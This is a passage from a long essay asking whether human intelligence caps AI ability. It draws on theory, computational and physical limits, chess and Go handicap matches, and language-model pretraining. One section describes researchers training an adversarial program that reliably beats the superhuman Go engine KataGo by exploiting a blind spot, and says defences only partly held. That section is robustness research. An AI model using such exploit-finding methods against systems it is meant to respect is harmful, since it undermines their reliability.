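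Agents A and B show why this is partly right. Each is better in one environment, so which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each environment gets. Kelly raised the possibility of a human ceiling, but his picture makes one less likely. If intelligence has hundreds of dimensions, a human ceiling would require people to be at the maximum on all of them, and his example of the squirrel shows that they are not.

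François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected on different grounds in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the seabed, because it is adapted to human life. This is a good reason to doubt that any real system could do well in all of Legg and Hutter's environments. It matters less for a system that only has to beat people at human work, because developers train AI on human writing, programs and data, and companies use it in offices and laboratories arranged to suit human minds. It matters more for work that depends on having a body or on knowing particular people.

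### The no-free-lunch theorems

Like Hoel, Chollet appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Similar theorems cover prediction. Suppose a string of zeros and ones begins with ten zeros, and we have to guess the next digit. Only two strings of eleven digits begin this way, one ending in zero and the other in one. If all strings are equally likely, someone who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will someone who expects it to break.

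Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which doesn't weight all environments equally. A string of eleven zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by a one, so it gets more weight, and an agent does better by expecting the pattern to continue. They accept that someone might prove a broader theorem limiting every computable agent, but knew of none. Their reply depends on Occam's razor, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on the exact weights.

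A simpler reply, close to the one Hoel's reader made about people and lizards, is that if all problems counted equally, a physicist would do no better than a random guesser. Physicists do much better because the world has regularities that a mind can learn and use, and a machine can use them too.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument over these questions in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search many possible sequences of moves.

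Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he called brains extremely general. He argued that a system with a general architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and today's large AI models come close to being such systems. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

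Much of this is a disagreement about the word "general". LeCun means something like a high score in all of Legg and Hutter's environments, which people surely wouldn't get. Hassabis means the ability to learn almost anything given "enough time and memory", which is a much weaker requirement because that may be more than any real system will ever have. Neither argues that people are at the ceiling. LeCun's argument depends on people being far below it at chess, and Hassabis concedes that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, may not play optimally. LeCun also describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is roughly what AIXI does.

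### Better at every task that matters

A system can exceed people even if there is no scale of intelligence. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 0.95 in both of the environments from the earlier example. C beats A and B whichever reference machine is used, because it does better in both environments and no choice of weights can put A or B ahead. Similarly, an athlete who won all ten events of a decathlon would win under any sensible way of adding up the points.

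C's advantage can't extend to every possible environment. Hutter had proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, however foolish. For any agent, there is an environment that gives the full reward for acting as that agent would at some crucial moment and nothing for acting otherwise. Some environments therefore reward only what a person would do, and no machine can do better than people in those environments.

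A system doesn't have to do well at every computable task to be superintelligent, because the tasks that interest people are a tiny part of what is computable. We can compare a system directly with the best people on each of these tasks, such as proving a theorem, finding a flaw in a program or winning a negotiation. If the system does better every time, it makes no practical difference whether the tasks have anything in common that we should call intelligence.

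Real AI systems usually do better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Kelly has a point in such cases, because any overall ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. But a system's weaknesses don't protect people from the risks at tasks where it is stronger. If nobody can find the flaws in a program that an AI system has written, it doesn't help that the system does badly at other tasks.

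## Limits set by logic, computation and physics

Real machines fall short of AIXI because logic, computation and physics all limit what they can do. Such a limit could support the idea of a human ceiling if it limited machines but not people, or if it limited both and lay only slightly above what people already achieve.

### Gödel's theorems and the halting problem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every step of a proof. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers. Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Gödel also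 showed that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Turing found a similar limit for computers in 1936. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D and does the opposite of what H predicts: it stops if H's answer is "runs forever", and runs forever if H's answer is "stops". H would then be wrong about D. Mathematicians could have used a working H to settle questions such as Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. H would only have to determine whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops.

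Faster hardware doesn't remove either limit, so both apply to a superintelligence running on any computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that they don't apply to people. For any machine that proves theorems by fixed rules, he said, a mathematician can construct G and see that it is true, although the machine cannot prove it. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and suggested that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate. If Lucas and Penrose are right, machines have a ceiling in mathematics that people do not.

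Turing had already answered this kind of argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that any particular machine will fail on some questions, but pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that a person who can answer a question that one machine can't has not outdone all machines, since another machine may be able to answer it.

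The main weakness of Lucas's argument is that G is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. A mathematician can prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true", but the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and people are unreliable judges of this. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that its axioms led to a contradiction. A system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do would be much harder to judge. Nobody knows whether human mathematical reasoning is consistent.

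Penrose tried to get round this in his 1994 book. He assumed that a mathematician's reasoning is sound, that she knows it is, and that she is some machine F. She could then work out the truth of a statement that F could not prove, which is a contradiction, so he concluded that she is not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the faulty assumption is that she knows her reasoning is sound, because this leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine.

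People also have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. A superb mathematician can also be unable to prove one particular statement. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI systems have now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which didn't require them to escape Gödel's theorems.

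### Problems that take too long

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a list of three-part conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. For 100 variables that is about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion billion choices every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

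Researchers have shown that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for thousands of other problems in which a proposed answer is easy to check, including many in scheduling and route planning. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Most experts believe no such method exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproved in late November 2026, when Aaronson wrote that a proof felt close for the first time.

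Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investor's blog, argues that complexity theory is a firmer basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can and cannot do. It is more precise, but even a proof of P ≠ NP would be poor evidence for a human ceiling, because it would concern worst cases and exact answers. It would mean that every fast method fails on some inputs, which might be rare or artificial. Engineers routinely check chip designs by solving 3-SAT-style problems with far more than 100 variables. They can do this because problems that come up in practice usually have structure that a program can exploit.

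An imperfect answer can also be useful. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities, but a fast method known since the 1970s always finds one at most 50 per cent longer, and other methods usually do much better. A route 1 per cent too long would be good enough for a delivery company. People can't find the perfect route through thousands of cities either, so this limit doesn't stop a machine from planning much better than any person.

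### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about 3-SAT that is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It states that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. A clever method might make *c* smaller, but if the hypothesis holds, each added variable would still multiply the time by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.

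The hypothesis is false. Genewein and colleagues listed "candidate refutations" by OpenAI and Anthropic among the achievements of current AI, and both companies have versions of their refutations in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. The method also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem.

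The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters much less, OpenAI's method takes

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps,

where the O hides a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* will do. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables. It is still about 0.5 for 10⁸⁰ variables, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

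The real method is even less useful in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

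So the refutation doesn't make any real problem easier, but it does weaken some arguments about ceilings. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that the known methods for many other problems were close to the best possible. Those conclusions may still be true, but they have lost that support. Experts treated the hypothesis as a reasonable working assumption for 27 years before an AI system showed that it was wrong, so an unproved limit is a weak basis for predicting where AI will stop. Proved limits are much firmer, and AI is now finding those as well, including an exact value for how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply large grids of numbers grows with their size.

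### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If the proof holds, developers could not reach the human level by training on data, let alone pass it.

They imagine a developer who has examples of situations and of what people do in them, and who must find a program, no longer than a given length, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. They then consider a second task, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The data are strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to determine which of two cases holds. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better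 than tossing a coin. A method that solved the developer's problem for any data would also solve this one, since we could run it on the strings and test the program it produced. They conclude that no practical method can solve the developer's problem.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof fails because it requires a method that works "for any data". A developer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Someone learning to predict people's chess moves, for instance, can rule out all the illegal ones. Guerzhoy also notes that the same proof would apply equally well to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, even though neural networks learned to do that years ago.

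Guerzhoy also doubts that the proof would be easy to repair. A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to account for the built-in tendencies of actual learning methods, which make some patterns much easier to find than others. It would be easy to prove that nobody could learn to predict some parts of human behaviour, such as the messages a person writes in a code with a secret random key, but the result wouldn't be very interesting because other people can't predict those messages either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning will produce human-level AI. But the theorem is another worst-case result, and it gives no reason to think that the data developers actually use are among the worst cases.

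### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, also argue that mathematics rules out human-level AI, but their argument is about mathematical models rather than the number of steps. A computer can only run a mathematical model, and they think nobody can make an adequate model of human intelligence. Their earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argues that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce it. Since general intelligence requires the ability to hold a conversation, the paper concludes that no machine can have it.

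In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that people and the world they live in are complex systems, which keep changing and never settle into a stable pattern. They illustrate one part of the difficulty with a gamble. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum, a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round, so almost everyone who keeps playing is eventually ruined. The process is called non-ergodic because the average over many players differs from what happens to one player over time. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic too, so the situations a machine will meet are never drawn from the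 same distribution as its training data, and good results in training guarantee nothing about the future.

Learning from a past that differs from the future is a real problem for machine learning, but people face it too, and they manage well enough without any guarantee. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's argument demands perfection from machines when imperfect action may be enough. Self-driving cars need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current kinds of model, because they haven't shown that no other kind could exist.

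Landgrebe and Smith argue that although the brain is a physical system, computers could not model it, because nobody could ever obtain equations and starting conditions covering its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They may well be right, but this only counts against copying a brain in detail. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means following the same internal steps, from simulating it, which only requires the same results. Most AI developers attempt neither. They train a program until it does a job well, which does not require equations for the brain.

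Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI is becoming generally capable. Test questions and their answers often end up in training data, so a high score may only show that the model has seen them before. OpenAI stopped reporting results on one well-known programming test in February 2026, after it examined 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Suspicion of published tests is reasonable, but when an AI system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it can't have memorised the proof.

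### How far above the brain the physical limits are

Physics sets limits on how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of energy or matter. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

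where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

To compare this with the brain, we need to estimate how much computing the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second are more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ are unlikely to be necessary. His estimates from what is known about neurons mostly fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. The uncertainty is very large because nobody knows how much of the detail in a neuron matters for thinking.

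A single arithmetic operation on ordinary computer hardware involves many operations on bits, so dividing 7 × 10²¹ by 10¹⁵, which gives seven million, overstates how far the brain is below the limit. If each arithmetic operation erases 1,000 bits, 20 watts allows about 7 × 10¹⁸ of them per second, or 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure. If the brain's work required 10²¹ per second, a conventional computer erasing bits at that rate could never do it on 20 watts, however good its design. The brain's energy efficiency could therefore be thousands of times below the limit, or there could be no room for a conventional machine to do better.

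But a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. On the same assumptions, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could perform more than 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second, enough for about 30 billion brains at the middle figure. Existing chips are far less efficient. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per second on 700 watts, so it uses more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid almost all erasure by making every step reversible, though nobody has built a practical machine of this kind.

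The limits for a given amount of matter are far higher. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that one kilogram can process at most *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram. Lloyd's computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy, and would be about as hard to control as a nuclear explosion. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can store. For the size and mass of a brain, the bound is about 2 × 10⁴² bits. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons at most, so even if each one stored several bits, the total would be more than 25 orders of magnitude below the bound.

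No engineer will get close to Lloyd's figure, so it is of very little use for predicting what AI will do. It does rule out the argument that human intelligence is a ceiling because physics allows no more computing than a brain performs.

### Do returns flatten much earlier?

More computing power doesn't necessarily bring more ability. Arle (2025) argues that returns flatten well before computing reaches its physical limits. This is clearly true for some tasks. If the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of its variables, each doubling of compute allows one more variable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion, which would add only 33 variables. A machine 10³⁰ times as fast as today's would add about 100. Extra compute also soon stops helping with tic-tac-toe and long-range weather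 forecasts.

Other tasks scale much better with compute. A computer with 10 billion times as much compute can sort a list billions of times as long. And when the compute needed for brute force grows exponentially with the size of a problem, a better method may avoid that growth by exploiting the problem's structure, as the programs that check chip designs do. A more capable system might find more of these methods, though some problems may not have any.

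Genewein and colleagues leave open how the ability of AI as a whole will grow with compute. Exponential growth in compute would produce exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to compute, but only steady progress if each equal step in ability needs several times as much compute as the last. Complexity theory can't settle this, because it covers precisely defined problems, and nobody has precisely defined the problem of running a company or designing a drug.

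Arle's conclusion is therefore probably right about many tasks, but it does not imply that AI will stop improving near the human level. The physical limits are so high that returns could flatten a billion times below them and still leave machines far ahead of people. To show that returns flatten near the human level, Arle would need evidence of how far human performance on particular tasks falls short of the best possible.

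## Chess and Go, where the gap above human play can be measured

Board games provide the kind of evidence that Arle's argument lacks. People and programs play under the same rules, and the records go back decades, so we can see how far programs have surpassed the best players and whether their progress slowed along the way.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. If players A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the formula for A's expected score per game is

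*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose A is 800 points below B. The exponent is then 800/400 = 2, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent. In a hundred games, A might manage two draws and lose the rest. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a rating measures results against other players and not the distance from perfect play.

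AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program from 1957 at about 800 Elo. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the human record, and by 2020 the best program was at 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year until they passed the best human level, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The 1957 rating is little better than a guess, and programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so their ratings may no longer be comparable with human ones. But progress did not slow at the human level, as it should have if that level were anything like a ceiling.

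Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to do the same, ending in 2017.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Go has far more possible moves than chess, so a program can't play well by searching through them all. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, programs before 2015 had beaten professionals of the top rank only with a head start of four or five stones. Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016) reported that experts had thought programs were at least a decade away from beating a professional without a head start.

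DeepMind first trained a neural network for AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time. The network then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself and shifting towards moves that led to wins. A second network learned to estimate who was ahead. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick out promising moves and the second to evaluate the positions they led to. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 a stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

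AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and played only against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, guided by its network's guesses about good moves and the likely winner. This search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who had won. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, a larger version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. DeepMind rated the Lee version at about 3,740, the Ke version at about 4,860 and AlphaGo Zero at about 5,185.

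A network that learns to predict human moves is trained to reproduce human play, including its mistakes. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the program and the rules decide who has won, so the program can keep improving after it surpasses every human player. DeepMind checked this by training a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

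DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in 2017 and more fully in 2018, applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it then won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's advantage must have come from better judgement about which positions to examine, which is closer to what Bostrom calls quality than to speed.

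### Giving people a head start

Once the weaker player almost never wins, we learn little about the size of the gap from more games on equal terms. A handicap measures it better, because we can increase the weaker player's head start until both sides win equally often.

In July 2026, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method. Shin started each game with two extra stones, a lead of about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes his victory to avoiding fights and playing for territory. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human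 to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result an encouraging sign of human capabilities. The result also puts the gap between KataGo and the best human player, given plenty of time, at around two stones.

The gap is probably larger for other professionals. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that the program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of casual games against professionals when it gives them two stones and each side has a minute per move. In *Code Name*, a forum thread about handicap matches, xela guesses that professionals need three or four stones.

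In chess, the stronger side can start without one of its pieces. Between strong players, a missing knight is normally enough to lose the game. The program Komodo Dragon played three matches without one of its knights against grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, that developers trained specially for such games. This version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

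Later matches used larger handicaps. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, July 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost to Leela 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried it, but only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14.

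Those were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and people do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event in which Leela started without a rook against 17 players, who had at least 90 minutes each. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71 per cent. By Elo's formula, that puts it 155 points above its opponents' average rating of 2166, at about 2321. With the same handicap, it had played at about 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters.

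So several hundred points of the gap at blitz exist because people play worse in a hurry. Leela's developers estimate that at slow speeds a player rated about 2400 would break even against it with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight, which is still an enormous advantage. The second estimate fits a slow match in January 2025, in which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with an extra knight, led 4–3 before the last game (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

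### What a real ceiling looks like

In checkers, the ceiling is known. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers worked backwards to find the result of all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also worked forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position with a known result. No player, however intelligent, can do better than draw against the program that uses this proof.

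The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, may already have been close to perfect play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates superhuman checkers to 1994, when Tinsley, the champion, drew six games with Schaeffer's program Chinook and then withdrew because of illness.

Nobody has solved chess, but it shows signs of a similar ceiling, because the best programs now draw most games that start from the normal position. Draws narrow the rating gap between programs. AlphaZero scored 57 per cent against Stockfish, with 155 wins and 839 draws, which is a lead of only about 52 points by Elo's formula. The lead is about 565 points if we count only the games that somebody won. A rating curve may therefore flatten because the game leaves little room for higher scores, even while one program still clearly outplays another. Organisers of computer tournaments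 often start games from lopsided positions to reduce the number of draws.

Go programs probably have more room left to improve. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the KataGo program against an exact solver, which always finds a perfect move but can handle only fairly simple positions. KataGo succeeded in 90.8 per cent of these matches, so even a program that beats every professional makes mistakes that a perfect player would not.

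Perfect play isn't always the best way to beat people, though. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run against anyone. To beat somebody who plays rock too often, you have to play paper more often, which a perfect opponent could exploit. Similarly, when Leela is a rook down, a perfect opponent would win easily, so it plays objectively bad moves that are hard for a person to answer. As AI Impacts points out, even in checkers a program could still get better at beating weaker players. The headroom against people therefore depends partly on how many mistakes they make.

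### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo also has a weakness that ratings don't show. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. In one attack, it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until too late. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports a 97.3 per cent win rate for the attacker against KataGo at a setting that is superhuman in normal play.

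The attacker loses to ordinary amateurs at Go. But people can learn its trick, and one of the researchers, a good amateur, used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024, researchers from the group that devised the attack tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained the program against them, and the other used a different type of neural network. All three defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each.

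A program can therefore be superhuman against every normal opponent and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. This makes an average score a poor guide to how a system will perform when someone is searching for its worst case. Such losses don't support the idea of a human ceiling, since people easily avoid the mistake and a better program could too.

### Can people learn what the programs know?

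People may be able to close some of the gap by learning from the programs. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that represented chess ideas. They kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. Four is a tiny sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn some of the ideas in AlphaZero's network from good examples.

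Players have been doing this less formally for years. Karlsson links a burst of creativity among Go players to the release of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that let people build tools showing the moves a program is considering. AI Impacts thinks the human record in chess is probably higher than it would have been without computers to learn from. But Shin's generation has had such programs to study for most of its professional life, and Shin still took a two-stone handicap. People can evidently learn some of what makes the programs strong, but they may be unable to use the rest because they can't calculate as far or as accurately in the time they have.

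### Why most work is harder to master than a board game

Games suit machines unusually well. Their rules never change, and a computer can tell at once who has won, whereas people may argue for years about whether a policy or business plan was good. Chess and Go players also see the whole board. Programs can handle hidden information too, and have beaten top professionals at poker, but poker's rules still specify exactly which cards might be hidden.

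The amount of practice that games allow may matter most. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, which would take around 5,000 years at one game an hour. Nobody can run a company or treat a patient 44 million times to see what works, and an accurate simulation would require much of the knowledge that the practice was supposed to provide. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, most easily on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

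## Language models trained on human writing

AlphaZero surpassed human chess players without studying any human games. Language models, however, start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (piece of text) in mostly human writing. If a model learns only to write as people do, it is hard to see how it could do better than people.

The way that pretraining scores a model makes this argument stronger than it may sound. Suppose people continue a passage with different tokens in proportions *p*, and the model gives those tokens probabilities *q*. Its average penalty is

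−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

The first term on the right depends only on the people. The second is never negative, and is zero only if *q* = *p*. A model therefore gets the best possible score by continuing every text as people would, in the same proportions. If 70 per cent of the people who answer a question online get it wrong, a model with the best possible score also gets it wrong 70 per cent of the time, and training penalises a model that is right more often.

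Even some researchers who expect superhuman AI accept much of this. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence on its own.

### Predicting a result is harder than writing it down

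The argument covers what a perfect model would write, but not the abilities it would need to write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained the difference in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). Suppose someone picks two primes, such as 83 and 97, multiplies them, and lists the product followed by its factors. A model that reads the list from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict 83 and 97. Multiplying large primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product if the primes are large enough.

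Much ordinary writing is harder to predict than to write. A chemist can copy a measurement from an instrument into a paper without being able to predict it, but a model can predict the number well only if it has learned some of the chemistry. A reporter describes yesterday's events, while a model has to predict them from the first few words of the story. The ceiling on predicting text can therefore be far above the ability of the people who wrote it.

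A model may never learn an ability that training rewards. Predicting most tokens depends on grammar, style and common facts, so a model can improve its average score a great deal without getting any better at predicting the results of experiments. Even a model that has an unusual ability may not use it to answer a question, because the most likely continuation is still what an ordinary person would write.

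Language models passed people at predicting the next token years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked about 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The people were right about 29 per cent of the time, and even fairly small models did better. Models also did better in a second experiment, which tested how well people judged the probabilities of different tokens. But the models of 2022 were much worse than people at reasoning. Their advantage at prediction probably came from learning which phrases and punctuation are common, so it didn't make them superhuman at much else.

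### Chess models that beat their teachers

Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested the imitation argument directly in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three language models on records of games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only to predict the next move, with no reward for winning and no searching ahead. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from games against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish.

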